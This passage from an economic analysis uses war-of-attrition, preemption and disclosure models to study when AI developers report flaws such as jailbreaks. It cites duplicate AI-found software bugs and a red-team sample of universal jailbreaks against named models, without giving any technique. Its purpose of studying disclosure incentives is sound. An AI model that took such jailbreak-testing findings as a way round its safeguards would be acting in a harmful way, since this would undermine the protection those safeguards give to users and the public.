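This is the formula for known costs with the expected lowest cost in place of c. As more developers join, the first factor rises from a half towards one, because each developer leaves more of the reporting to the others, and the expected lowest cost falls. For costs uniform between zero and $20 million, the expected lowest cost in millions is 20/(n + 1), which is $6.7 million for two developers and $2.9 million for six. The two effects cancel exactly when a third developer joins, but with each developer after that, the fall in cost outweighs the rise in the first factor.

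### Why more developers may not help

The delay shrinks towards zero in that example only because a developer's cost can be close to zero. Suppose instead that costs are uniformly distributed between $4 million and $20 million. The figures below are again illustrative, with d at $1 million a week.

| Developers | Average weeks to first report, every cost known to be $8m | Costs private, $0–20m | Costs private, $4–20m |
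|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Very many | 8.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

With a minimum cost of $4 million, the delay rises until there are four developers, then falls slowly, but never below four weeks. If the others' combined hazard rate were above 25% a week, even a developer with the lowest possible cost would prefer to wait, so nobody would report. The rate therefore can't stay above 25%, however many developers there are. Only lowering the minimum cost, for example by subsidizing reporting, would reduce the four-week minimum delay.

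*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2026; latest version October 16, 2026) proves a general form of this. In a very large group, the share of the good's value lost to waiting approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the value of the good. Bliss and Nalebuff's result that the loss disappears is the special case in which the lowest cost is zero. That case seems unrealistic for AI developers, since even a report with no legal or commercial consequences takes engineers' time. But few companies build leading models, so the large-group limit matters less here than the top rows of the table, where adding a company can delay the first report.

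All of these figures depend on the assumption that developers with the same cost behave the same way. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that private information does not guarantee this, because the game generally has a continuum of other equilibria in which players behave very differently based on a visible difference that doesn't affect their payoffs. If everyone expects a particular company to report, the expectation can be self-fulfilling even if that company's costs are no lower than anyone else's.

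### When developers differ in ways everyone can see

When developers know each other's reporting costs, the one with the higher cost can be more likely to report first. Suppose reporting would cost developer A $4 million and developer B $12 million, and each loses $1 million for every week that neither reports. In the equilibrium where both report at random times, each must report at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between reporting now and waiting. B's hazard rate must be 25% a week, because A's weekly loss is a quarter of its reporting cost, and A's must be 8.3%, because B's weekly loss is a twelfth of its cost. B, whose cost is three times A's, reports at three times A's rate and is first in 75% of cases. Levin finds the corresponding result for prizes strange and suggests that the weaker player would more realistically give up at once.

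A small doubt about whether the other developer will ever report is enough to produce that outcome. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of never reporting, whatever the harm. A developer has no reason to keep waiting once it is certain that the other will never report, and in equilibrium both must reach that certainty at the same moment. If B reports at a rate of 25% a week, the chance that it is still silent falls to 5% in 12 weeks. At its rate of 8.3% a week, A would need 36 weeks. A can make up the difference only by reporting at the start with a probability of about 86%, so A, the developer with the lower cost, usually reports immediately.

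Bilodeau and Slivinski reach a similar conclusion by giving the game a fixed end. Suppose both companies know that they will retire the affected models in 20 weeks. After week 8, B has no reason to report, because less than $12 million of harm remains. A would still report as late as week 16. So at week 8, A knows that B will never report, and A reports. Just before week 8, B would rather wait for A than pay $12 million, so A can't gain by waiting until then. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so A reports on the first day. In their general model, the volunteer is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, other things being equal. But the argument works only if everyone knows everyone's costs, which is a strong assumption for competing companies.

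Li combines unequal players with private information and allows any number of them. Each player has a publicly known cost c of providing a public good and a private value v for it, and discounts the future at a rate r. Delaying the good for a moment costs the player r(v − c) per unit of time, and it saves c if someone else acts. The player is therefore indifferent when the others' combined hazard rate is

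r(v − c)/c = r(v/c − 1).

A developer's value from a report, v, and its cost of making one, c, affect its choices only through the ratio v/c. A developer with a value of $40 million and a cost of $10 million behaves exactly like one with a value of $20 million and a cost of $5 million. Li's private values can therefore stand for private costs. Dividing each developer's payoffs by its value makes a report worth 1 to every developer and leaves each with a private cost of c/v. This changes none of their choices, but it does not preserve the size of their losses in dollars.

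Li's formula also fits the earlier model. Suppose a flaw costs a developer d a week and has a 5% chance each week of ceasing to matter, perhaps because the companies replace the affected models. Ending the harm is then worth v = d/0.05, or $20 million if d is $1 million, and r in the formula is 5%. The required hazard rate becomes d/c − r. For a reporting cost c of $8 million, it is 7.5% a week instead of 12.5%, so developers report more slowly when the problem might go away by itself. A developer whose reporting cost is above $20 million never reports. In the earlier model, every developer eventually reported because the harm would otherwise have continued forever.

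Li assumes that every player has some chance of being one that never acts. This leaves a single equilibrium, apart from differences that have no chance of affecting play. In it, at most one player has a positive probability of acting at the very start. If two did, each would prefer to wait an instant and see whether the other acted. At least two players must be active from the start, because one alone would have nobody to wait for. Each of the others may do nothing until its own later starting date, however much it wants the good.

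To illustrate the pattern with Li's formulas, suppose a report costs each of three developers $10 million. The value of ending the harm is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $40 million for developer A, zero to $30 million for B and zero to $20 million for C. The flaw again has a 5% chance each week of ceasing to matter.

| Developer | Chance of reporting at once | Can first report | Chance of being unwilling ever to report |
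|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | At the start | 25% |
| B | 0 | Just after the start | 33% |
| C | 0 | After 5.8 weeks | 50% |

A reports at once if its value is above $30 million, since it then cares more than B or C could. C stays silent for nearly six weeks even if its value is $20 million, its maximum, because A and B are likely enough to report soon. A regulator that heard nothing from C in the first month would therefore learn nothing about how much C cared or whether it was willing to report. The chance that none of the three would ever report is about 4%.

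In this example, the chance that a report arrives before the flaw ceases to matter is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. Li proves that for uniform distributions of this kind, the chance depends only on the highest value any player could have. Raising C's maximum from $20 million to $30 million would leave it at 75%, because A and B would slow down just enough to cancel C's greater willingness to report. With other distributions, the two effects don't cancel exactly. In one of Li's numerical examples, doubling the lowest player's maximum raised the measure of speed from 0.426 to 0.463, while in another it lowered the measure from 0.821 to 0.805. So persuading the least concerned company to care more could slow reports slightly.

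When a developer reports depends on what others believe about its value as well as on the value itself. Suppose two developers have the same costs and the same range of possible values, but everyone thinks B's value is more likely to be high. A expects B to report soon, so A waits longer. B therefore has less to gain by waiting and reports earlier than A, even if their values are the same. Li concludes that the player others believe cares most ends up having to go first. A developer with a reputation for taking safety seriously might therefore make more than its share of the reports, and each developer has a reason to seem less concerned than it is.

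Li illustrates these results with a case from international security. In October 2011 attackers killed all 13 crew members of two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong River. Within months China, which had previously had little direct stake in the area's drug trade and violence, took the lead in organising joint security with Myanmar, Thailand and Laos. Under the model, the explanation would be that the attack raised how much China could value security there. This is a plausible reading of one case, made after the event, and China's ambitions in the region could explain its behaviour equally well.

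### How far the results depend on their assumptions

In the calculations, one report ends the harm, but a fix for a jailbreak is usually only partial. If a report would stop only half the weekly harm, waiting costs each developer half as much, and every delay doubles in the model without an end date. For two developers with known costs of $8 million, the delay would be eight weeks instead of four.

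One report may also fail to persuade anyone. A regulator might want a second company to confirm a finding before it acts, and rivals might suspect a competitor of exaggerating. In Klemperer and Bulow's model, if developers keep suffering the harm until enough of them have reported, each one's timing depends on how many can stay silent, not on how many must report. Six developers from whom a regulator needs two reports therefore follow the same timetable as five from whom it needs one, because four can stay silent in either case. If costs are uniformly distributed between zero and $20 million, the first report comes after 1.9 weeks on average and the second after 6.5 weeks, compared with 2.4 weeks when one report is enough. Requiring confirmation would therefore delay action by about four weeks.

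The pattern changes if a developer's own losses end when it reports. Klemperer and Bulow find that, in this case, all but the last of the players who have to give in do so immediately, and they are the ones with the least to gain from holding out. The developers with the least to lose by reporting would therefore submit every required report except the last immediately, and the remaining developers would wait for one another to submit that one.

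The assumption that costs are independent is more doubtful. Much of the cost of a report depends on things that affect all developers, such as how severely the government treats companies that come forward. After the order against Fable 5, every developer had reason to raise its estimate. Suppose, at the extreme, that all developers have the same cost, that they all know it, and that it is equally likely to be any amount up to $20 million. The average delay is then 5 weeks with two developers and 8.3 with six, instead of the 3.3 and 2.4 weeks found with independent costs. Extra developers speed up the first report only because one of them may have an unusually low cost compared with the others, which can't happen if all the costs rise and fall together. Real costs probably have a shared part and a private part, so the average delay for any given number of developers should lie between the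 shared-cost and independent-cost figures.

Another assumption in the models is that every developer has found the flaw and knows that the others have too. If only two of six exposed companies had found it, and both knew that no one else had, the delay for two developers would apply. In practice, neither would know how many others it was waiting for.

A developer may not know what reporting would cost it until it asks its lawyers, and Morath shows that it might prefer not to ask. Two people can each find out for free what volunteering would cost them, and each can see whether the other has done so. If nobody volunteers by a certain time, one of them is chosen at random to do the job. Both find out their costs when the time limit is long, but staying ignorant can be an advantage when it is short. Someone who doesn't know their cost prefers to wait for the random choice, and a rival who has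 learned that their own cost is low may then volunteer at once. No authority currently picks AI developers at random to report, so this is a warning for anyone designing a reporting rule.

Every developer in these models would rather that another one reported, but people do not always feel this way. The experiment in *Let George Do It* found that some subjects preferred to do a costly good deed themselves, some would do it only if nobody else would, and some would rather leave it undone. A company has different motives, but it could also want to be the one that reports if doing so earned it enough credit with a regulator.

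## Reporting before another developer does

A company that wants credit for a report has to make it before a rival does. The first company to report also gives officials their first account of the flaw, including how serious it is and whose models have it. A company that reports a week later has to argue against that account if it disagrees. If the flaw is in a rival's model, a report may drive away the rival's customers or, as with Fable 5, take the product off the market for a while. A developer that has known about a flaw for months without reporting it may also fear that a rival's report will reveal the delay.

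### When each developer can see what the other has

Suppose A and B have the same finding and each knows the other has it. Checking makes a report more valuable, because testers can confirm that a jailbreak works repeatedly, measure which requests it covers and try it on other models. After t weeks of checking, the first report is worth 10 × (1 − e^(−t/2)) million dollars to the developer that makes it. That is $3.9 million after one week, $6.3 million after two and $9.2 million after five. The developer that reports second gets $2 million.

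If both developers plan to report after five weeks, A can gain by reporting a day earlier, since its report will be only slightly worse and is sure to be first. B then does better to report a day before A. Each keeps undercutting the other until they report after about three days of checking, when a first report is worth only $2 million instead of the more than $9 million it could have been worth. At that point neither gains anything by being first, and each would rather be second than report any earlier.

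Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out this logic for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt has an advantage. With two firms, the threat of preemption pushes the first adoption so early that leader and follower earn the same. This result need not hold with three or more firms.

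How soon A and B report depends on the payoff for reporting second. If the second reporter got $6 million, they would check for 1.8 weeks instead of three days. If the second reporter got nothing, they would report at once, without checking.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when the gain from going first is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium. A and B could reach a similar outcome if officials gave each of them full credit for a joint report, because neither would then gain by reporting alone first. They would still need to agree on a date, since a company that expects its rival to report early has a strong reason to do the same.

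### When rivals work in secret

AI developers seldom know how far a rival's testing has progressed. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that cannot see how much each other's discoveries have improved. Each firm's discovery gains value in jumps of random size at random times, and each firm pays a running cost to stay in the race. The first to stop receives the value of its own discovery, and the other gets less than it would have by stopping first. For a developer, a jump might be learning that a jailbreak for cyber requests also works for biological ones.

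In the paper's equilibrium, a firm stops once its discovery is worth more than a threshold that falls over time. All a firm knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't stopped yet, so the rival's discovery must still be below the threshold. But the longer the race goes on, the more improvements the rival has probably accumulated, and the more likely its next one is to end the race. Each firm therefore becomes willing to stop with a less valuable discovery. In the first week, a developer might hold out for a jailbreak that works in five subjects, but by the eighth week it might report one that works in two.

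Secrecy slows the race because a firm that can't tell whether its rival is close has less to fear. If the firms could see each other's progress, each would lower its threshold, and the thresholds would collapse much as the dates did for A and B. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that when results are more likely to leak, firms may rush to patent less important inventions. Rumours about a rival's testing could similarly lead AI developers to report sooner and with less to show. Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that when research is costly, stronger patents can delay disclosure by making it more worthwhile to wait for a better invention. A larger reward for the first reporter could likewise delay reports if it grew with the importance of the finding.

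A developer may not know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies two competitors that enter at random, secret times, so neither learns of the other until one moves and ends the game. Here too, private information tends to preserve some of the gain that the competitors would lose if they knew they were racing.

### How long to check a finding

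Scientists face the same choice between improving a result and publishing it before someone else does. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them before publishing. A simple version of the problem gives an exact publication date.

Let k be the speed of checking, so that after t weeks a report has reached 1 − e^(−kt) of its full value. Let ρ be the hazard rate of a rival reporting the same finding first, and r the rate at which the developer discounts the future. If a rival's report leaves the developer with nothing, a plan to report after t weeks is worth

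e^(−(ρ + r)t) × (1 − e^(−kt)).

Further checking raises the report's value at a proportional rate of k/(e^(kt) − 1) a week, which shrinks as the work progresses. Waiting costs ρ + r a week. The best date is the one at which the two are equal:

t = ln(1 + k/(ρ + r))/k.

The table uses invented values, k = 0.5 and r = 0.02 a week, so its results illustrate the trade-off but are not estimates of how long a real developer would wait.

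| Hazard rate of a rival's report (ρ) | Chance of a rival's report in any week | Best date to report | Share of full value reached | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 weeks | 96% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.3 weeks | 81% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 1.6 weeks | 54% | 53% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.8 weeks | 33% | 45% |

At the highest rate, the developer reports after less than a week, with a third of the value it could have reached. A rival still reports first more than half the time.

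The hazard rate ρ depends on how often rivals discover the finding, and hardly at all on how long they check it. Suppose each rival discovers it at a constant rate and then checks it for three weeks before reporting. After the first three weeks, the rival's hazard rate for reporting equals its hazard rate for discovery. Five rivals that each have a 2% chance of discovering the finding in any week therefore give a ρ of about 0.1 per week.

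So the developer that is better at finding flaws can check them for longer. If A discovers a flaw of this kind at a rate of 0.3 a week and B at 0.1, A checks for 3.3 weeks because B is slower to find the same flaw, while B checks for 1.9 weeks. Bobtcheff and colleagues reach the same conclusion about researchers who differ in creative ability.

Assuming that the second developer to report gains nothing may exaggerate the rush. If a developer could finish its checks after a rival's report and still collect half the value, it would wait 4.2 weeks instead of 3.3 when ρ is 0.1, and 1.9 weeks instead of 0.8 when ρ is 1.

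The speed of checking matters at least as much. Testers can often tell within days whether a jailbreak works. With k = 5, a report reaches half its full value in a day, and even when ρ is 1 the developer reports after two and a half days with 83% of the value. Showing that a model would help someone make a weapon can take months. With k = 0.05, a developer without rivals would check for 25 weeks and reach 71% of the full value, but with a ρ of only 0.1 it would report after seven weeks with 29%. Competition therefore reduces the value of reports about dangerous capabilities much more than the value of reports about jailbreaks. If AI tools speed up checking as much as they speed up discovery, reports come sooner but are no less thorough, because the share of full value reached, k/(k + ρ + r), does not fall when k and ρ rise by the same factor.

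*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players who can pay for information about whether a risky action will succeed. The first to act earns more, and neither can see what the other is doing. If both are already fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which neither checks anything and each immediately chooses at random whether to act or give up. This equilibrium exists even when information is free, because gathering it takes time and the other player may act first. A developer whose early test suggests a dangerous capability could be in this position, with a strong reason to report the result or drop it before anyone repeats the test.

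### What haste costs

Structural biology offers unusually good evidence on rushed work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each protein structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They used facts available before each project began to predict how often other researchers would cite the structure. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations over two months faster than those at the 10th, and the faster structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

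Hill and Stein found a weaker relationship among federally funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the relationship isn't fully explained by promising proteins being harder to solve. In a survey experiment, researchers also planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought competition was strong. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A regulator can likewise lift an order based on a bad report, but the company won't get back the sales it lost in the meantime.

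A reporter in a hurry is especially likely to get the severity wrong, and in software most such errors overstate it. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, has written on daniel.haxx.se that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by Stenberg on the same site, the maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong, and they lowered the only "medium" rating to "low". Part of the gap arose because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner was also not racing anyone, so the case shows how often reports overstate severity but not that haste is the reason.

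Curl's maintainers could correct the ratings because they know the code. An official who receives a report about an AI model may have no independent way to judge it. If the reporter competes with the company whose model has the flaw, a rating that is too high benefits the reporter and harms the other company.

One safeguard is to ask for a test the recipient can run. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page, which sets the rules for reporting flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, requires every report to include a way to reproduce the problem. A jailbreak report can meet a similar standard with a set of prompts and a success rate, which anyone with access to the model can test in an afternoon. A claim about weapons is much harder to confirm, partly because few people have the expertise and the test itself may be dangerous.

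An early report can still be better for the public than a thorough one. If it includes the prompts, the affected companies can start on a fix while the reporter keeps checking. An early report does harm mainly when officials treat it as a finished assessment.

### How often others find the same flaw

Software maintainers have received far more duplicate reports since researchers began using AI to look for bugs. In April 2026 a vulnerability coordinator for several large open-source projects raised the problem on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily discover any flaw a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo.

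Other maintainers replied that they had seen duplicate reports. Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote that several independent groups using language models had submitted the same flaw during its embargo, but didn't say how often this happened. Greg KH (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, wrote that duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

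Bagnall didn't say how long the duplicates took to arrive, and the hazard rate depends heavily on that. If a third of bugs had a second report within four weeks of the first, the rate would be about 0.1 a week. If the second reports came within one week, it would be 0.4. The best checking time in the example above is 3.3 weeks at the lower rate and 1.6 weeks at the higher one.

The kernel's developers have since changed their rules and now tell people who find a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". They ask finders not to publish the code that triggers the bug, which maintainers can request privately. In an announcement quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed "enormous duplication" on people using the same tools to find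 the same things. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports* explains that the private list made this worse because people sending in bugs couldn't see what others had already reported.

Stanley suggested another cause, that AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so one person's discovery could help the next person make it. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports a strong objection from the developer Greg Dahlman that embargoes of at most 14 days are far shorter than the time it takes to train a new model. A simpler explanation is that people are running similar tools on the same code.

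Some rediscoveries happen without AI. The developer who accidentally ended the Dirty Frag embargo five days early told iTnews that he had spotted the weakness in a public code change and had not used AI.

The maintainers' accounts are consistent, but they are mostly impressions from people handling far more reports than before. Duplicate reports would increase if more people were searching, even if each searcher were no more likely than before to find a given bug. Either change would raise ρ, so the difference matters little to a developer deciding when to report. Duplicate counts also exclude anyone who found the flaw and told nobody, including attackers.

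A vendor of AI services in the discussion doubted the pattern because it had sent about a dozen bugs to one major project and had not been told that any were duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports, and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling people when a report is invalid. He argued that even one attacker with a similar tool would make an embargo dangerous.

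Evidence from actual attacks is more reassuring. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). CyberScoop (2026) reports that this matched the rate for all vulnerabilities disclosed in the period. If attackers were rediscovering AI-found flaws much faster than other flaws, the rate would probably be higher, although prompt patching could hide the difference.

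### From software bugs to jailbreaks

These observations all concern software bugs, mostly in open-source code. Anyone can download the Linux kernel and run the same tool on the same code, so it's not surprising that people find the same bugs. The leading AI models run on their developers' own servers. An outsider can only send requests and study the answers, and the developer can change a classifier or close an account during the search. Rediscovering a particular jailbreak should therefore usually take longer than rediscovering a bug in public code.

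The strength of a model's safeguards probably matters more than this general difference. If FAR.AI's random sample is representative, more than six million of the possible attacks are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Two testers searching at random would each soon find one. They would almost never find the same one, but many of their attacks would share techniques, so once the first tester reported a jailbreak, the second would have little new to tell a regulator. That counts as rediscovery when choosing a date, and the hazard rate could be as high as it is for software.

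FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who does find one has probably used a less obvious method or has knowledge that outsiders lack. Others are therefore likely to take longer to find it. A company that assumed others rediscover such jailbreaks at the same rate as kernel vulnerabilities would do far too little checking before reporting one.

Software maintainers also worry that a fix will reveal the flaw. Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a published patch, which is a reason for everyone to release patches at the same time. A new classifier on a company's own servers reveals much less, because outsiders can't read it and can only notice that some requests no longer work. A developer can therefore fix its own model without immediately alerting everyone else to the flaw, which gives it more time to check its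 report.

A developer can also look for evidence of rediscovery directly. An open-source maintainer usually can't see who is examining the code, but an AI developer can search its own records for other users trying the same technique. If several unconnected accounts have started using it within a week, ρ is high and the developer should report soon. Finding no such accounts is less informative, because people may be using the technique on a rival's model, where only the rival can see them.

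## What a developer can infer from silence

A developer deciding when to report a flaw often has no evidence about a rival except that the rival has not reported it. The rival may not have found the flaw, may have found it and be waiting, or may have found it and never intend to report it. Fear of legal trouble could explain the last choice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop whose participants warned that companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks unless the law protects them.

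### Weighing the explanations

Suppose A has found a flaw and thinks there is a 60% chance that B has found it too. If B has it, B reports at a hazard rate of 0.25 a week, so the chance that B would stay silent for four weeks is e^(−0.25 × 4), or 37%. If B doesn't have it, B is certain to stay silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that B has the flaw after four silent weeks:

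(0.6 × 0.37)/(0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4) = 0.36.

After eight silent weeks it is 17%.

This assumes that B either had the flaw at the start or never finds it. If B could also discover it later, at a rate of 5% a week, A's estimate would fall only to 45% after four weeks. It would never fall below 20%, which is the discovery rate divided by the reporting rate. If A was sure at first that B did not have the flaw, A should grow more worried as the silence continues, because B has had more time to look. After four weeks, A's estimate would rise from zero to 12%.

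B might also be a company that never reports flaws. Suppose the 60% is made up of a 45% chance that B has the flaw and would report it at the usual rate, and a 15% chance that B has it and will keep it secret. The table again leaves out new discoveries.

| Weeks of silence | B has not found the flaw | B has it and may still report | B has it and will never report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
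| 4 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| 8 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 12 | 70% | 4% | 26% |

However long A waits, it can't tell from silence whether a company has found nothing or will never report, because both kinds of company would behave the same way. The chance that B has the flaw therefore never falls below 27%. To learn more, A could try the jailbreak on B's model from time to time. If it suddenly stops working, B has probably found it and fixed the model without telling anyone.

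### Less reason to wait, and less reason to hurry

With the earlier figures of $1 million a week in harm and $8 million for a report, waiting in a war of attrition is worthwhile only while the chance of a rival's report is above 12.5% a week. If A ignores the possibility that B will never report, it initially estimates that chance at 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, so it waits. After 1.6 weeks of silence, A thinks B is only 50% likely to have the flaw, which lowers the estimated chance of a report to 12.5% a week, so A reports.

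That calculation takes B's reporting rate as given. If B has the same costs and doubts as A, and both follow the same strategy, that rate must leave each indifferent between reporting and waiting. The chance that a rival is still silent after t weeks must then be e^(−t/8). It can't fall below 40%, the chance that the rival has nothing to report, and it reaches 40% after 7.3 weeks. Any developer that has the flaw will have reported it by then, so doubt about the rival limits how long the standoff can last. If both have the flaw, the first report arrives after 1.9 weeks on average, compared with four weeks when each knows that the other has it. If only A has it, A waits an average of 3.1 weeks before reporting, even though B has nothing to report.

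In a preemption game, the same silence gives A less reason to hurry. Suppose A is checking a finding at the speed used in the earlier table (k = 0.5, with a discount rate of 0.02) and would gain nothing by reporting second. If the chance of B reporting stayed at 15% a week, A would do best to report after 2.7 weeks. Because the chance falls as B stays silent, A does best to wait 3.3 weeks, when its report has reached 81% of its full value instead of 75%.

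Silence reassures a developer only if the developer seriously doubts that it has a rival. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, each firm was certain that it had a rival, so silence had the opposite effect.

### How companies hide bad news by saying nothing

Regulators, customers and investors also have to interpret a developer's silence. In the simplest economic theory, a company can't hide its test result from them by staying silent. Suppose everyone knows that each company has tested its model, and a company can publish its result truthfully at no cost. The company with the best result publishes it. Outsiders then think less of the companies that haven't published, so the next best publishes too. This continues until only the company with the worst result is left, and it has nothing to gain by publishing.

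Dye (1985) explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why this may not happen. If outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. The manager publishes any result above a threshold and withholds the rest. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) states formally that the threshold falls as the probability that the manager has information rises.

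Let q be the probability that a company has no result, and F(x) the chance that a result is at most x. If publishing is free, the threshold τ satisfies

q × (average result − τ) = (1 − q) × ∫ F(x) dx, from the lowest possible result to τ.

Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is a 60% chance that its developer has tested it. A developer that has a score then discloses it only if it is above a threshold of 39, and outsiders treat a silent company as if its score were 39. A company whose model scored 10 therefore does much better by saying nothing. About 37% of silent companies are hiding a score, and those scores average 19. The rest have no result, and their models would average 50. The weighted average of the two groups is 39. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) describes the market's discount for silence in the same way.

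If outsiders think there is a 90% chance that a company has tested its model, the threshold for disclosing a score falls to 24. Fewer companies stay silent, but a larger share of them, 68%, are hiding a score. A developer that advertises its large testing team therefore finds it harder to hide a bad result by staying silent.

A company may also stay silent because publishing would be expensive. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines this explanation with lack of information by giving every company a disclosure cost that only it knows. A company with no information is treated as having an infinite cost, so Dye's model is the case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. When costs are low or a company's value is very uncertain, greater uncertainty about the costs makes disclosure less likely. Standard penalties for AI developers that report flaws might therefore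 encourage disclosure, because outsiders would be less likely to attribute a developer's silence to an unusually high cost. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely.

Company filings show that outsiders can conclude little from silence about AI. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This doesn't prove that they were hiding anything, because the law requires them to disclose only the risks that matter to investors, and the incidents came from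 public databases. But an investor who assumed that a company had no AI incidents because its filing mentioned no AI risks would often have been wrong.

### When one company's bad news brings out another's

A company that has been hiding a bad result may publish it when outsiders start to expect something worse. In the example, outsiders treat a silent company as if its model had scored 39. Suppose an independent test then shows that models of this kind are weak, and outsiders lower their estimate for silent companies to 20. A company that has been hiding a score of 30 now gains by publishing it. Jung and Kwon pointed out that when a company answers bad news with reassuring evidence, outsiders can conclude that it had been withholding that evidence.

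Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, modeled this with public news that everyone expects at a later date. They found that bad public news can trigger immediate disclosures, while good news slows them, so only bad announcements cluster.

A company that expects public news may also wait for it before disclosing its own results. A disclosure can't be taken back, so publishing now means giving up the chance that good news will raise outsiders' opinion of the company by more than its own result would. Acharya's summary of the paper describes a possible "information blackout" in which companies disclose nothing voluntarily until the news is out. An AI developer that expects an independent ranking of jailbreak resistance next month could have the same reason to hold back its own results, so a regulator should conclude little from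 its silence before the ranking is published.

*Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes older examples of companies following one another. Other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, and other waste management companies followed when Chambers Development took a write-off on its waste disposal arrangements.

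Companies can also start disclosing at the same time because they are responding to the same event. Microsoft warned investors of five types of AI risk in 2018, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that at the end of 2022 no more than 5% of the companies they studied disclosed any given type. The share disclosing any AI harm then rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 46% two years later. Companies seem to have responded to ChatGPT rather than to Microsoft's warning. Some other company had nearly always had a similar incident in the previous year, however, so the data can't rule out that companies also learned from one another's incidents. The same uncertainty affects any explanation of the disclosures that followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

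### Stopping a dangerous race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't immediately see what their rivals have done. Their model is about stopping development of a risky technology, not reporting flaws. Two firms improve the technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

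Suppose each firm immediately sees the other stop. After a certain date, a firm would want to stop if its rival did, because the hazard rate of disaster exceeds the rate at which further development raises its profit. Neither firm continues past that date in any equilibrium, because each knows that if it stops then, its rival will see this and stop too, which ends the danger. In one version of the model, development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year. If the hazard rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year, both firms stop after 2.3 years.

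When news of a stop takes time to arrive, a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing. A firm that stops first falls behind until the other finds out, and the disaster may come before then. If news is slow enough, in one equilibrium both firms race until the disaster, although in others they stop. If news is fast enough, both always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the date. The average overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the delay.

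Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is a type of firm that never stops. They measure trust by the odds that it is not, and find three zones:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, the firms can stop together on a common date, but neither will stop first by itself. Racing until the disaster is therefore also an equilibrium.
- With high trust, a firm may be willing to stop first. Two firms that are both capable of stopping might still race forever, but the chance of this falls with the square of the odds. At twice the odds needed to enter this zone, it is at most 25%.

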